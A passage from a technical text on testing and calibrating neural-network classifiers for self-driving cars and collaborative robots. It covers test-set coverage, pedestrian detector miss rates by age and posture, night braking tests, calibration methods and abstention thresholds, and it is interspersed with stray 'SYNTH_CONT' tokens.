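combinations. With 43 classes of sign, the data have 74,304 cells to fill, and the example has about 52,000 images. Even if no two images fell in the same cell, 30% of the cells would be empty.

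Hawkins asks for images only of viable combinations, and many combinations are impossible. For instance, the sun does not cause glare in the dark. If glare occurs only in bright light, the number of cells halves to 37,152, with an average of 1.4 images per cell. Setting aside 20% of the images for internal testing, as Hawkins does, leaves 1.1 per cell. Real images are also concentrated in dry, clear daylight, so many cells will still have none. A classifier with a 5% miss rate misses one image in 20 on average, so a tester would need about 740,000 images to expect even one miss per cell.

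Few developers could collect that many. They can collect fewer, but they must then acknowledge that they are assuming a network which copes with fog and with half-hidden signs separately will also cope with half-hidden signs in fog. A smaller plan is to cover every pair of conditions, which takes at least 16 combinations per class instead of 1,728. This plan can miss failures that occur only when three conditions are present at once. One of the cases that Hawkins adds on the advice of experts combines fog, a partly hidden sign and low light.

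The example has too few images of heavy rain, so the developer makes more, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. Staff check a random sample. The generated images fill the empty cells, but the network may learn the quirks of the generated rain, and the developer can detect that only with real images from some of the same cells. The developer can also shrink the operating domain. The network in the example kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5, and Hawkins suggests that the car might be allowed to drive only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need a way to measure fog.

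All of the images come from German roads, although the car is for the UK. Hawkins proposes removing signs that UK roads do not have, but this does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. British give-way signs have words on them, while German ones are blank. A round sign with "50" on it looks much the same in both countries but means miles per hour in the UK and kilometres per hour in Germany. Hawkins also calls for equal numbers of images of every sign in the UK regulations, but the regulations define hundreds of signs and the data have 43 classes. The stop sign is least affected because it is almost the same in both countries, though it usually stands on the other side of the road. The camera also differs, but Hawkins accepts it because its resolution is identical and its performance comparable.

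### Which people detectors miss

For a pedestrian detector, the list of conditions has to include characteristics of the pedestrians, such as age and skin tone. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled pedestrians in 8,311 street images by age, sex and, for some, skin tone, and ran eight research detectors on them. They counted only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. On average, the detectors missed 44% of children and 24% of adults. The table below gives the average miss rates by day and night. The skin tone labels come from only one of the four image collections, so the skin tone rows can be compared with each other but not with the other rows.

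| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19% | 38% |
| Children | 41% | 63% |
| Male | 17% | 33% |
| Female | 17% | 37% |
| Lighter skin | 27% | 47% |
| Darker skin | 27% | 44% |

The more accurate detectors did not have a smaller gap between their miss rates for children and adults. Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest adults (5%) but missed 27% of children, about five times the adult rate. PRNet missed the most adults (45%) and missed 61% of children. An earlier paper, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), compared 33 mostly older methods and found that 27 of them missed children more often than adults, at 1.3 times the adult rate on average.

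Li and colleagues suggest that size is part of the reason, because a child fills fewer pixels. A 1.1-metre child at 50 metres looks as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult at 80 metres, so a detector that needs a certain number of pixels finds the child later. These figures are for single camera images, and a robotaxi that combines many frames with lidar and radar should miss far fewer people. But a child who is small in one frame is also small in the next, so the misses will cluster, as they do with a faded stop sign.

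An overall error limit does not protect children, because they made up only 3% of the people whom Li and colleagues labelled by age. A detector that misses half of the children and 3.6% of the adults still finds 95% of everyone. Children therefore need their own limit and enough images to check it. The night figure for children is weak evidence because the only collection taken entirely at night contained just 68 of them.

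The evidence on skin tone is less clear. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested eight detectors on people with lighter and darker skin. When the predicted and labelled boxes had to overlap by at least 0.75, average precision was 67% for lighter skin and 56% for darker skin. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it was 92% and 91%. The detectors were thus about equally good at finding both groups, but they drew looser boxes around people with darker skin. A loose box can distort estimates of a person's position and speed, which is a different hazard from failing to detect the person.

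Only 100 people in that test had darker skin. Wilson and colleagues calculated that they would need about 4,000 people with darker skin and 12,000 with lighter skin to confirm a gap of five points. Li and colleagues used 3,513 people from the same image collection and found no significant difference in average miss rates, though three of their eight detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by two to four points. On this evidence, age affects detection far more than skin tone does, but both studies could have missed a gap of a few points in either direction.

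A pedestrian's posture also affects how often detectors miss them. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22% of people on average. The miss rate was 6.3 percentage points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind, and 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together, who are usually standing still, than for people with their legs apart or bent. It rose by 21 points when something hid an ankle, knee or hip, compared with 12 for a hidden arm or shoulder joint and 5 for a hidden eye, ear or nose. These differences remained among people who did not look small. A side view and hidden legs occur together when someone steps out between parked cars.

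More training can help one group and hurt another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a version of YOLOv12 further on pedestrian images. After this training, a hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points, compared with 33 before. But the gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points, and the overall miss rate at the threshold used rose from 20% to 23%. A developer therefore has to recheck every group each time the network changes.

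Checking an error limit for a group of people requires labels that distinguish that group. *PMMA* (2026) reports that few driving datasets separate wheelchair users, or people with walkers or canes, from other pedestrians. It introduces more than 28,000 labelled images with nine categories of pedestrians who use mobility aids.

### Reflective clothing at night

Kidd and Spivey's night tests, in which a Honda and a Mazda did not slow for a dummy with reflective strips, also covered other clothes. IIHS published the average speed reduction for each outfit with no street lighting, with 10 lux and with 20 lux, the level the US government recommends. The figures below are for low-beam headlights.

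| Clothing | Honda: none / 10 / 20 lux | Mazda: none / 10 / 20 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% / 9% / 39% | 30% / 31% / 84% |
| White | 0% / 95% / 62% | 38% / 33% / 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% / 0% / 0% | 53% / 58% / 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

More light did not always help. The Honda slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10, and the Mazda slowed slightly less for it each time the light increased. On an unlit road, the reflective jacket helped the Mazda but not the Honda. An engineer who tested only black clothing would have learned little about the other three rows. The Subaru stopped in time in every run but one, so these failures are avoidable.

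Newer tests had mixed results. In *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA, the American motoring association, drove four cars at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing an unlit road. The dummy wore ordinary clothes in five runs and a US road worker's high-visibility shirt and trousers in another five. The table shows the number of runs in which each car avoided the dummy.

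| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The Honda gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five night runs with the dummy in high-visibility clothes, although by day it avoided the dummy in the same clothes every time. This failure is not apparent in the combined results for all the cars, which avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs when it wore ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 when it wore high-visibility clothes. Five runs are too few to establish a rate, and the Malibu's improvement could be chance. The Honda's result deserves more weight because IIHS had found a similar failure in another Honda model.

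Cars have improved since 2019, when AAA ran the same night test on earlier versions of these four models and none reacted in any run. IIHS has also raised the requirements for its top award, and a car now needs a good rating for pedestrian braking to earn it for 2026.

### How much distance a late detection costs a robot

For a robot that works beside people, engineers can express the error limit as a distance. The robot has to stop before a person reaches it, so it must begin to brake while the person is still far enough away. Robot safety standards calculate this separation distance roughly as

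$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + c$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ the robot's speed towards the person. The robot takes a time $t_r$ to detect the person and start braking, and then a time $t_s$ and a distance $d_s$ to stop. The allowance $c$ covers measurement errors and a hand that reaches ahead of the body. The standards assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second.

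Take a robot arm that moves at 1 metre a second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and stops in another 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. With an allowance of 0.2 metres, the distance is

$$1.6 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.56 \text{ metres}$$

At ten frames a second, every missed frame adds 0.1 seconds to the reaction time and brings the person and the arm 0.26 metres closer. That is more than the allowance, so a single missed frame can end in contact. Six missed frames use up the 1.56 metres, and the arm hits the person at full speed before it begins to brake.

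The designer can compensate for missed frames by having the arm brake at a greater distance or move more slowly. If the arm begins to brake at 2.34 metres, it can tolerate three missed frames. If it moves at 0.25 metres a second and its stopping time falls in proportion, the basic distance shrinks to 0.74 metres. If the classifier locates a person's body but not an outstretched arm, the allowance must be larger. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective equipment, uses 0.85 metres for an arm's reach.

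Robot standards generally require "performance level d" for a function that protects people in this way. ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard that defines the levels, sets this at a dangerous failure rate between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. If a worker approaches the arm ten times an hour, even the upper limit allows only one miss in ten million approaches. A classifier that detects 19 out of 20 workers in every frame but never detects the twentieth would fail about once every two hours, which is 500,000 times the limit. If the classifier instead missed 5% of frames independently, and the system could tolerate three missed frames, it would miss four in a row about once in 160,000 approaches, still more than 60 times the limit.

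Performance level d applies to failures of the control system, and the usual calculation does not count cases where a classifier misses someone while all its parts are working. The worker's injury is the same either way, so a designer who relies on the classifier alone to stop the arm should hold its misses to the same rate as those failures. Few camera classifiers could come close to that rate. It is more practical to use a laser scanner certified for the final stop and have the classifier slow the arm earlier.

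## Making the confidence score match the error rate

Robot arms and cars can use a classifier's confidence score to decide when to slow for a probable hand or pedestrian. Whether they slow often enough depends on how closely that score matches the classifier's real error rate. An engineer can measure the mismatch on labelled images and easily correct much of it after training. It is harder to keep the correction accurate at night, in fog and for people who rarely appear in the test images.

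### Measuring the mismatch

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence score $p$, a share $p$ of its answers is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. No test can check this for every $p$, because a score such as 0.9132 may occur only once. Testers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar scores and compare the average score in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

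$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|acc_m - conf_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and $acc_m$ and $conf_m$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 detections.

| Detections | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
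| 100 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.063. Because the classifier is overconfident in every bin, this corresponds to 63 more errors than expected from its confidence scores, 180 instead of 117.

The largest gap is in the 0.80 bin, but the 0.98 bin is more dangerous. Its scores imply 12 errors, but it has 42, and a planner is least likely to be cautious about answers with such high scores. ECE treats a gap of five percentage points the same at 0.98 as at 0.55. The maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses, is the largest gap in any bin, so here it would report only the gap in the 0.80 bin. An assessor should therefore check the error rate in the top bin separately.

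ECE can also be too low. If half of the answers in a bin are overconfident and half underconfident, the two errors cancel out. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that binning tends to understate the true mismatch.

Testers check a detector's calibration by comparing its scores with its precision, and the result depends on which boxes they include. A detector can output hundreds of boxes with scores near zero. Nearly all of these boxes are false, so their scores are almost perfectly calibrated, and including them lowers the average calibration error. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) evaluate only the boxes that a system in use would keep.

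### Why training pushes confidence up

Most classifiers train by minimising cross-entropy, which for each image is the negative logarithm of the score given to the correct class. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and car, raising the first logit to 8 cuts the loss for a pedestrian from 0.066 to 0.001. Once the network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, further training reduces the loss mainly by raising the network's confidence.

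On new images, the network gets some answers wrong. If the object in the example is really a cyclist, raising the first logit from 4 to 8 increases the loss from 3.1 to 7.0. This penalty would keep the scores down if it occurred often in training, but a large network makes almost no errors on its training images.

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network to sort small photographs into 100 classes. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss on those images got worse because its probabilities became less reliable.

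"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks," by Guo and colleagues, started much of the current concern about overconfidence. The networks they tested typically had an expected calibration error of 4% to 10%, and the 110-layer network had 12.7%. In LeNet, a much smaller and older network, average confidence was close to accuracy. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did networks trained with weaker penalties on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown the cause.

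Some newer networks are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their scores imply. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared six classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and found underconfidence in the three most recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). Near people, an underconfident classifier is safer than an overconfident one, although it may make the car slow down needlessly.

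A developer can't assume that a recent network will stay underconfident on images from a car's camera. When Hekler and colleagues trained ConvNeXt and BEiT further on pictures of skin and then degraded the pictures, calibration error rose along with classification error, as it had in older networks. On degraded ImageNet images, the calibration error of ConvNeXt and BEiT had fallen. Hekler and colleagues attribute the difference to the vast number of images similar to ImageNet's that the two networks had seen before that test.

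Calibration also varies widely among detectors. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes. On other clear scenes, three versions of YOLO had an ECE of about 0.02, Faster R-CNN had 0.20, and DETR, a transformer-based detector, had 0.44. DETR also detected objects poorly in this test, with a mean average precision of 0.28 against 0.68 for the best YOLO, so the result is weak evidence against transformers in general.

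### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every logit by the same number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + e^{z_2/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

Dividing logits of 4, 1 and 0 by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.00, and the confidence score for pedestrian falls from 0.94 to 0.74. A temperature below 1 raises the scores of an underconfident network. The temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

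To find $T$, the engineer runs the trained network on labelled images it did not train on and picks the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy. This takes a fraction of a second once the logits are available, and in the car it adds only one division per logit. Suppose the 1,000 detections in the table came from a classifier with two classes. A temperature of 1.55 would turn scores of 0.98, 0.80 and 0.55 into 0.92, 0.71 and 0.53, and the ECE would fall from 0.063 to 0.007. The engineer would then have to reset any threshold the planner applied to the old scores.

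The measured gains are large for such a small change. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 12.7% to 1.0%, and that of Hekler and colleagues' ConvNeXt from 9.4% to 1.6%.

Detectors often need a more flexible correction, because their errors differ between classes. Isotonic regression fits a staircase-shaped curve that converts each old score into a new one without reversing their order. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on two detectors that locate road users in three dimensions, one using cameras and the other lidar. The table gives the calibration error for detections in familiar conditions.

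| Correction | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| One temperature per class | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Isotonic regression per class | 3.0% | 1.9% |

Some researchers instead change the training so that the detector learns to give better scores. Kuzucu and colleagues compared one such method, Cal-DETR, with isotonic regression, which corrects the scores after training. They found that isotonic regression's calibration error was more than seven percentage points lower on a standard set of everyday photographs. Correcting the scores afterwards also takes much less computation than retraining the detector.

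*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that all of these corrections treat each label as certain. If half of labellers would call a grey shape 80 metres away a cyclist and half would call it a pedestrian, the data contain only one of those labels, and the engineer fits the scores to it.

### Ensembles, dropout and single-pass methods

Temperature scaling gives two objects with identical logits the same confidence, even if only one resembles the training data. An ensemble can sometimes tell them apart. The engineer trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their outputs, which tend to be similar for objects like those in the training data and to differ for other objects. If five networks give a figure on a recumbent tricycle pedestrian scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30, the average is 0.76, even though three of the scores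 are 0.95 or higher. Running five networks takes about five times the computation and memory of running one.

Dropout sampling gets varied answers from a single network. The software switches off a random selection of the network's internal units, runs the image through, and repeats this with other selections. The method needs no memory for additional networks, but it still has to run each image several times.

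Single-pass methods are meant to avoid the repetition. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly from Mercedes-Benz, starts from a DETR-type detector, which searches an image with a set of learned "queries" that can each find one object. One way to train such detectors uses five groups of queries and discards four afterwards. GroupEnsemble keeps all five and runs them side by side, with no exchange between them. An object's final score is the highest score from any group multiplied by the share of groups that found the object. If three of the five groups find a pedestrian and the highest score is 0.90, the final score is 0.54.

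Yang and colleagues tested these methods on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and on the same scenes with simulated fog that cut visibility to 150 metres. The times cover only the decoder, the last part of the detector.

| Method | Decoder time | Size (million parameters) | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 10.7 ms | 43.2 | 11.8% | 17.1% |
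| Dropout sampling | 18.4 ms | 43.2 | 10.9% | 14.6% |
| Ensemble of five | 53.4 ms | 89.3 | 9.8% | 12.1% |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.4 ms | 43.5 | 10.4% | 14.4% |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 18.4 ms | 43.5 | 10.4% | 14.0% |

The ensemble was the best calibrated, but it added a delay of 43 milliseconds, and a car at 40 km/h travels almost half a metre in that time. It needed less computation than a full ensemble because its five members shared the part of the network that first processes the image. Dropout sampling was as fast as GroupEnsemble only because Yang and colleagues ran its five samples in parallel.

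In clear scenes, none of these methods improved calibration by more than two percentage points. Isotonic regression improved it more for both of Beemelmanns and colleagues' detectors. However, the spread of the boxes also shows how uncertain an object's position is. Every method in the table roughly doubled a score that combines detection accuracy with the quality of these position estimates. In the San Francisco accident, Cruise's software misjudged the woman's position, which a better class score could not have corrected.

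Ensembles do not always help. When Beemelmanns and colleagues used an ensemble of six networks for their camera detector, calibration error rose slightly, from 8.6% to 9.1%, and mean average precision fell from 38% to 33%. Dropout sampling also made calibration slightly worse. The software that matches boxes from different networks to the same object merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers. People in a crowd also stand close together, so a developer should test an ensemble on crowded scenes before relying on it.

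### Fog, rain and night

Engineers fit a temperature to the error rate on a particular set of images, so the corrected scores may be wrong in other conditions. Suppose answers scored 0.90 are right 90% of the time in clear weather, but fog lowers accuracy on similar images to 70%. The score will stay at 0.90 unless fog also shrinks the gaps between the logits. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also says that corrections fitted to data from the original setting rely on too optimistic an estimate of accuracy in the new one.

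*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard comparison. They degraded images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply under stronger distortion. Ensembles performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help under moderate or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

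Correcting confidence scores can make calibration worse on distorted images. Distortion tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, this partly cancelled the underconfidence of the recent networks, so their uncorrected scores became better calibrated as the images got worse. Temperature scaling had already removed that underconfidence, so distortion pushed the corrected scores toward overconfidence. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the strongest.

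Results on driving data are less discouraging. Beemelmanns and colleagues also tested their detectors on data with ten kinds of simulated corruption, including snow, fog and darkness. Without correction, the average calibration error was 13.0% for the camera detector and 22.5% for the lidar detector. Isotonic regression for each class, fitted only on clean data, reduced these errors to 7.4% and 7.1%, which are still several times the errors on clean data. Correcting the camera detector with a single temperature reduced its error only to 12.3%. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that ordinary corrections did little better than no correction, which matches this temperature result but not the results for isotonic regression.

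Their own method adjusts the correction for each object according to how closely its internal features resemble those of training objects. Under corruption, the errors were 7.2% and 6.9%, a small improvement that took about nine milliseconds of computing on a data-centre processor. The method helped more when they fitted the correction on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore, where the camera detector's error was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% using ordinary isotonic regression.

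For an engineer on a limited budget, isotonic regression for each class is the best first step. The images used to fit it should include the rain, fog and darkness of the operating domain, and the engineer should report the calibration error for each condition separately. Correcting the scores does not make the detector itself more accurate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews tests in which isotonic regression improved calibration in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

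### What a low average can hide

Calibration error doesn't account for people the detector misses, because a missed person has no score. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) raised this objection to the usual measures, and Mahin and colleagues' night results show how much it matters. The ECE of their best detector, YOLO11m, improved from 0.021 on clear days to 0.014 at night, so an assessor who looked only at calibration would conclude that it worked slightly better at night. The share of its "person" boxes that were right hardly changed, at 75% by day and 74% at night, but the detector found only 36% of the people at night, compared with 55% by day.

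Good calibration overall can also hide overconfidence about a small group. Suppose a classifier gives its answer a score of 0.90 for each of 1,000 people, of whom 970 are adults and 30 are children. If it is right about 91% of the adults and 58% of the children, it is right about 90% of everyone and looks well calibrated. It is unclear whether real pedestrian detectors have this fault, because Li and colleagues, like Khoshkdahan and colleagues, measured how often detectors missed people in each group, not whether the confidence scores matched the detectors' accuracy.

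*FairCal* (2021) found a similar gap in systems that check whether two photographs show the same person. After correction, the scores were well calibrated overall but not for each ethnic group. The calibration error was largest for white faces, on which the systems were more accurate than their scores implied. A developer therefore can't assume that the groups with misleading scores are the small ones.

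Checking each group takes a lot of data. With the 68 children in the night collection that Li and colleagues used, a tester could measure an accuracy of 90% only to within about seven percentage points. Measuring it to within one point would take about 3,500 children, all with scores near 0.90, and the tester would need about as many more for every other score and condition. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin-cancer classifiers, notes that methods for guaranteeing calibration across many groups typically need tens or hundreds of thousands of examples.

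A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and useless, as Ovadia and colleagues point out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 image regions contain a pedestrian. A classifier that gives every region a 0.10 chance of containing one has a calibration error of zero, but its scores are no help in deciding where to brake. A better classifier, whose calibration error is also practically zero, gives 0.90 to 100 regions, of which 90 contain a pedestrian, and 0.011 to the other 900, of which ten do.

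The Brier score distinguishes the two classifiers. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 if a pedestrian is there and 0 if not. The classifier that always outputs 0.10 gets 0.090, and the better one gets 0.019 (lower is better). An assessor should ask for the Brier score, the calibration error and the miss rate.

### The chance that the whole machine stays safe

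A vehicle moving at 70 km/h endangers a pedestrian far more than one moving at 5 km/h, even if the classifier gives a 95% chance in both cases that the object is a pedestrian. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) therefore calibrates the predicted chance that the whole machine will be in a safe state a given number of frames ahead.

Mao and colleagues tested safety predictors on a simulated racing car that should stay on its track, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car, the Donkey Car, that should stay in its lane. In each system, a neural network turns camera images directly into commands. A separate predictor uses recent images and commands to estimate the chance that the system will stay safe. Some versions do this in one step, while others first forecast what the camera will see and then assess the forecast. Mao and colleagues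 then correct the estimate with whichever of seven methods, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression, gives the lowest calibration error on held-out runs.

For the simplest one-step predictor, the correction cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.072 to 0.008 for predictions 60 frames ahead on the racing car, and from 0.280 to 0.075 for predictions 90 frames ahead on the Donkey Car. It helped less with another Donkey Car predictor, where the ECE for predictions 60 frames ahead fell only from 0.210 to 0.197.

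Mao and colleagues also put an error bound on each prediction using conformal prediction, which derives such bounds from held-out examples. The bounds were meant to hold 95% of the time and held in 96% to 99% of cases. For the racing car they averaged 0.09, so a predicted chance of 0.90 meant a true chance between about 0.81 and 0.99. The bounds apply to the average over a group of similar predictions, so the danger at a particular moment can be much greater.

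The guarantee also assumes that conditions stay the same. When forecast images of the racing car were badly distorted, the network that assessed them classified 53% of unsafe situations as safe, compared with 0.4% for normal images. Adjusting the network slightly for each new image, without any labels, reduced the figure to 7%. Mao and colleagues expect the error bounds to widen for unfamiliar manoeuvres, but their method fixes the bound for each range of scores in advance. An unfamiliar scene with a high score therefore gets the same bound as familiar scenes with that score.

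To use this method near people, a developer would need many examples of unsafe outcomes. Mao and colleagues worked mainly with simulators partly because real driving data contain so few unsafe outcomes. For the Donkey Car, they labelled more than 10,000 images in five to ten hours, and nobody got hurt when it left its lane. A developer can't collect collisions with pedestrians this way, so the predictor would have to learn from simulations and near misses. Its stated chance of safety would be calibrated to those until the developer had tested it in enough real driving.

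## Choosing when the classifier should decline to decide

When a classifier is calibrated, predictions with a score of 0.60 are correct about 60% of the time, but someone still has to decide what the machine does at that score. The classifier can abstain, which means it declines to give a class because it is too unsure, and the machine takes a precaution such as slowing down. Abstaining too rarely puts people at risk, but abstaining too often leaves the machine crawling or standing still, so the right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

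### A threshold from costs

C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1. If the classifier's best answer has a chance $p$ of being right, answering costs $1-p$ on average. Abstaining is cheaper when $1-p$ is greater than $\lambda$, or

$$p < 1 - \lambda$$

If abstaining is a tenth as bad as an error, the classifier should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. *WisdomNet* (Tran and Aygun, 2026) repeats this rule from a textbook and adds that a designer also needs to know how many cases the classifier will decline.

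The rule treats all errors as equally bad, which is wrong near people. Suppose a car's penalty is 10,000 for hitting a person, 10 for needless hard braking and 1 for slowing down. These figures are invented, and so is the assumption that slowing down always prevents the car from hitting the person. If $p$ is now the chance that a person is in the car's path, the average penalties are as follows.

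| Action | Average cost | Cheapest when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | $10{,}000p$ | below 0.0001 |
| Slow down | 1 | between 0.0001 and 0.9 |
| Brake hard | $10(1-p)$ | above 0.9 |

Proceeding and slowing have equal expected loss when $10{,}000p = 1$, and slowing and hard braking do when $10(1-p) = 1$. The car should therefore slow down whenever $p$ is between 0.0001 and 0.9. If it could only proceed or brake hard, it would switch at about $p = 0.001$, so it would accept ten times as much risk before reacting.

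The upper limit depends heavily on how well slowing is assumed to prevent collisions. If slowing prevents only 99 of every 100, its average loss rises to $1 + 100p$, and hard braking becomes the best action when $p$ is above 0.08 instead of 0.9, while the lower limit hardly changes. A car that is too close for slowing to be enough should therefore brake hard on much weaker evidence.

### Whether 0.0001 means one in 10,000

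The decision to proceed depends entirely on very small probabilities. Suppose slowing down has a loss of 1, and proceeding has a loss of 10,000 if a person is present and zero otherwise. The classifier gives each region in a group of image regions a 0.00005 probability of containing a person, but one in 1,000 of them does. The car proceeds because the expected loss calculated from the classifier's probability is 0.5, which is less than 1. The true expected loss is 10, ten times the loss from slowing down.

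This mistake would barely change the usual calibration measures. It adds at most 0.00095 to the calibration error, about a fifteenth of the 0.014 that Mahin and colleagues measured for their best detector at night. It worsens the Brier score by less than one part in a million.

Correcting the scores can also change the smallest ones by a large factor. With two classes, the temperature of 1.55 from the earlier calibration example raises a score of 0.0001 to 0.0026. A good overall fit is weak evidence that either score is right.

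The engineer can check this directly by collecting regions that score below the limit from many different scenes and counting the people in them. If about 30,000 independent regions contain nobody, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true proportion of such regions containing a person is below 0.0001.

Many detectors cannot support the rule because they discard low-scoring boxes before the planner receives them, so an empty list of boxes is weak evidence that the road is clear. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested pedestrian detectors at a threshold of 0.25, which is 2,500 times the limit in the example.

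### Error rates among accepted answers

Since small probabilities are hard to verify, engineers often choose a threshold from results on labelled cases instead. In this approach, called selective classification, the classifier answers when its score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. The table applies three thresholds to the 1,000 detections from the earlier calibration example.

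| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100% | 180 | 18% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 132 | 14.7% |
| 0.98 | 60% | 42 | 7% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage for every possible threshold. It shows how many cases the classifier must decline to reach a given error rate. The curve depends only on whether wrong answers score lower than right ones. With two classes, temperature scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can repair calibration without improving the curve.

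An error rate measured on test cases may be low by luck. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a statistical test that allows for this. They apply it to whole tasks performed by a simulated robot arm, but it works the same way for a classifier. For each candidate threshold, the engineer counts the errors on held-out cases and calculates the probability of seeing that few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. The threshold passes only if that probability is small.

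Suppose the error rate on accepted answers must not exceed 1%, and the engineer accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad threshold. With 1,000 accepted answers, a threshold passes if at most four are wrong, because a classifier with a true error rate of 1% would do that well only 2.9% of the time. If the engineer compares ten thresholds, a bad one is more likely to pass by chance, so the engineer divides the 5% risk among them and allows 0.5% for each. A threshold then passes only if at most two answers are wrong, which is a measured error rate of 0.2%.

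### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. The classifier outputs a set of classes instead of one, and the set contains the true class at least as often as the engineer requires. The example below uses 99 calibration cases and a 10% error allowance.

1. Run the trained classifier on 99 labelled images that it did not train on.
2. Score each image as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A pedestrian who gets 0.94 for "pedestrian" scores 0.06, and one who gets 0.10 scores 0.90.
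3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The rank is $(99+1) \times 0.9$, rounded up if necessary.
4. For a new image, score every class in the same way and keep those at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.80, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.20. If the classifier gives an object a probability of 0.94 for pedestrian, the set contains only that class, and the machine can act on it. If it gives a distant figure 0.50 for pedestrian and 0.45 for cyclist, the set contains both classes, and the machine treats the result as an abstention.

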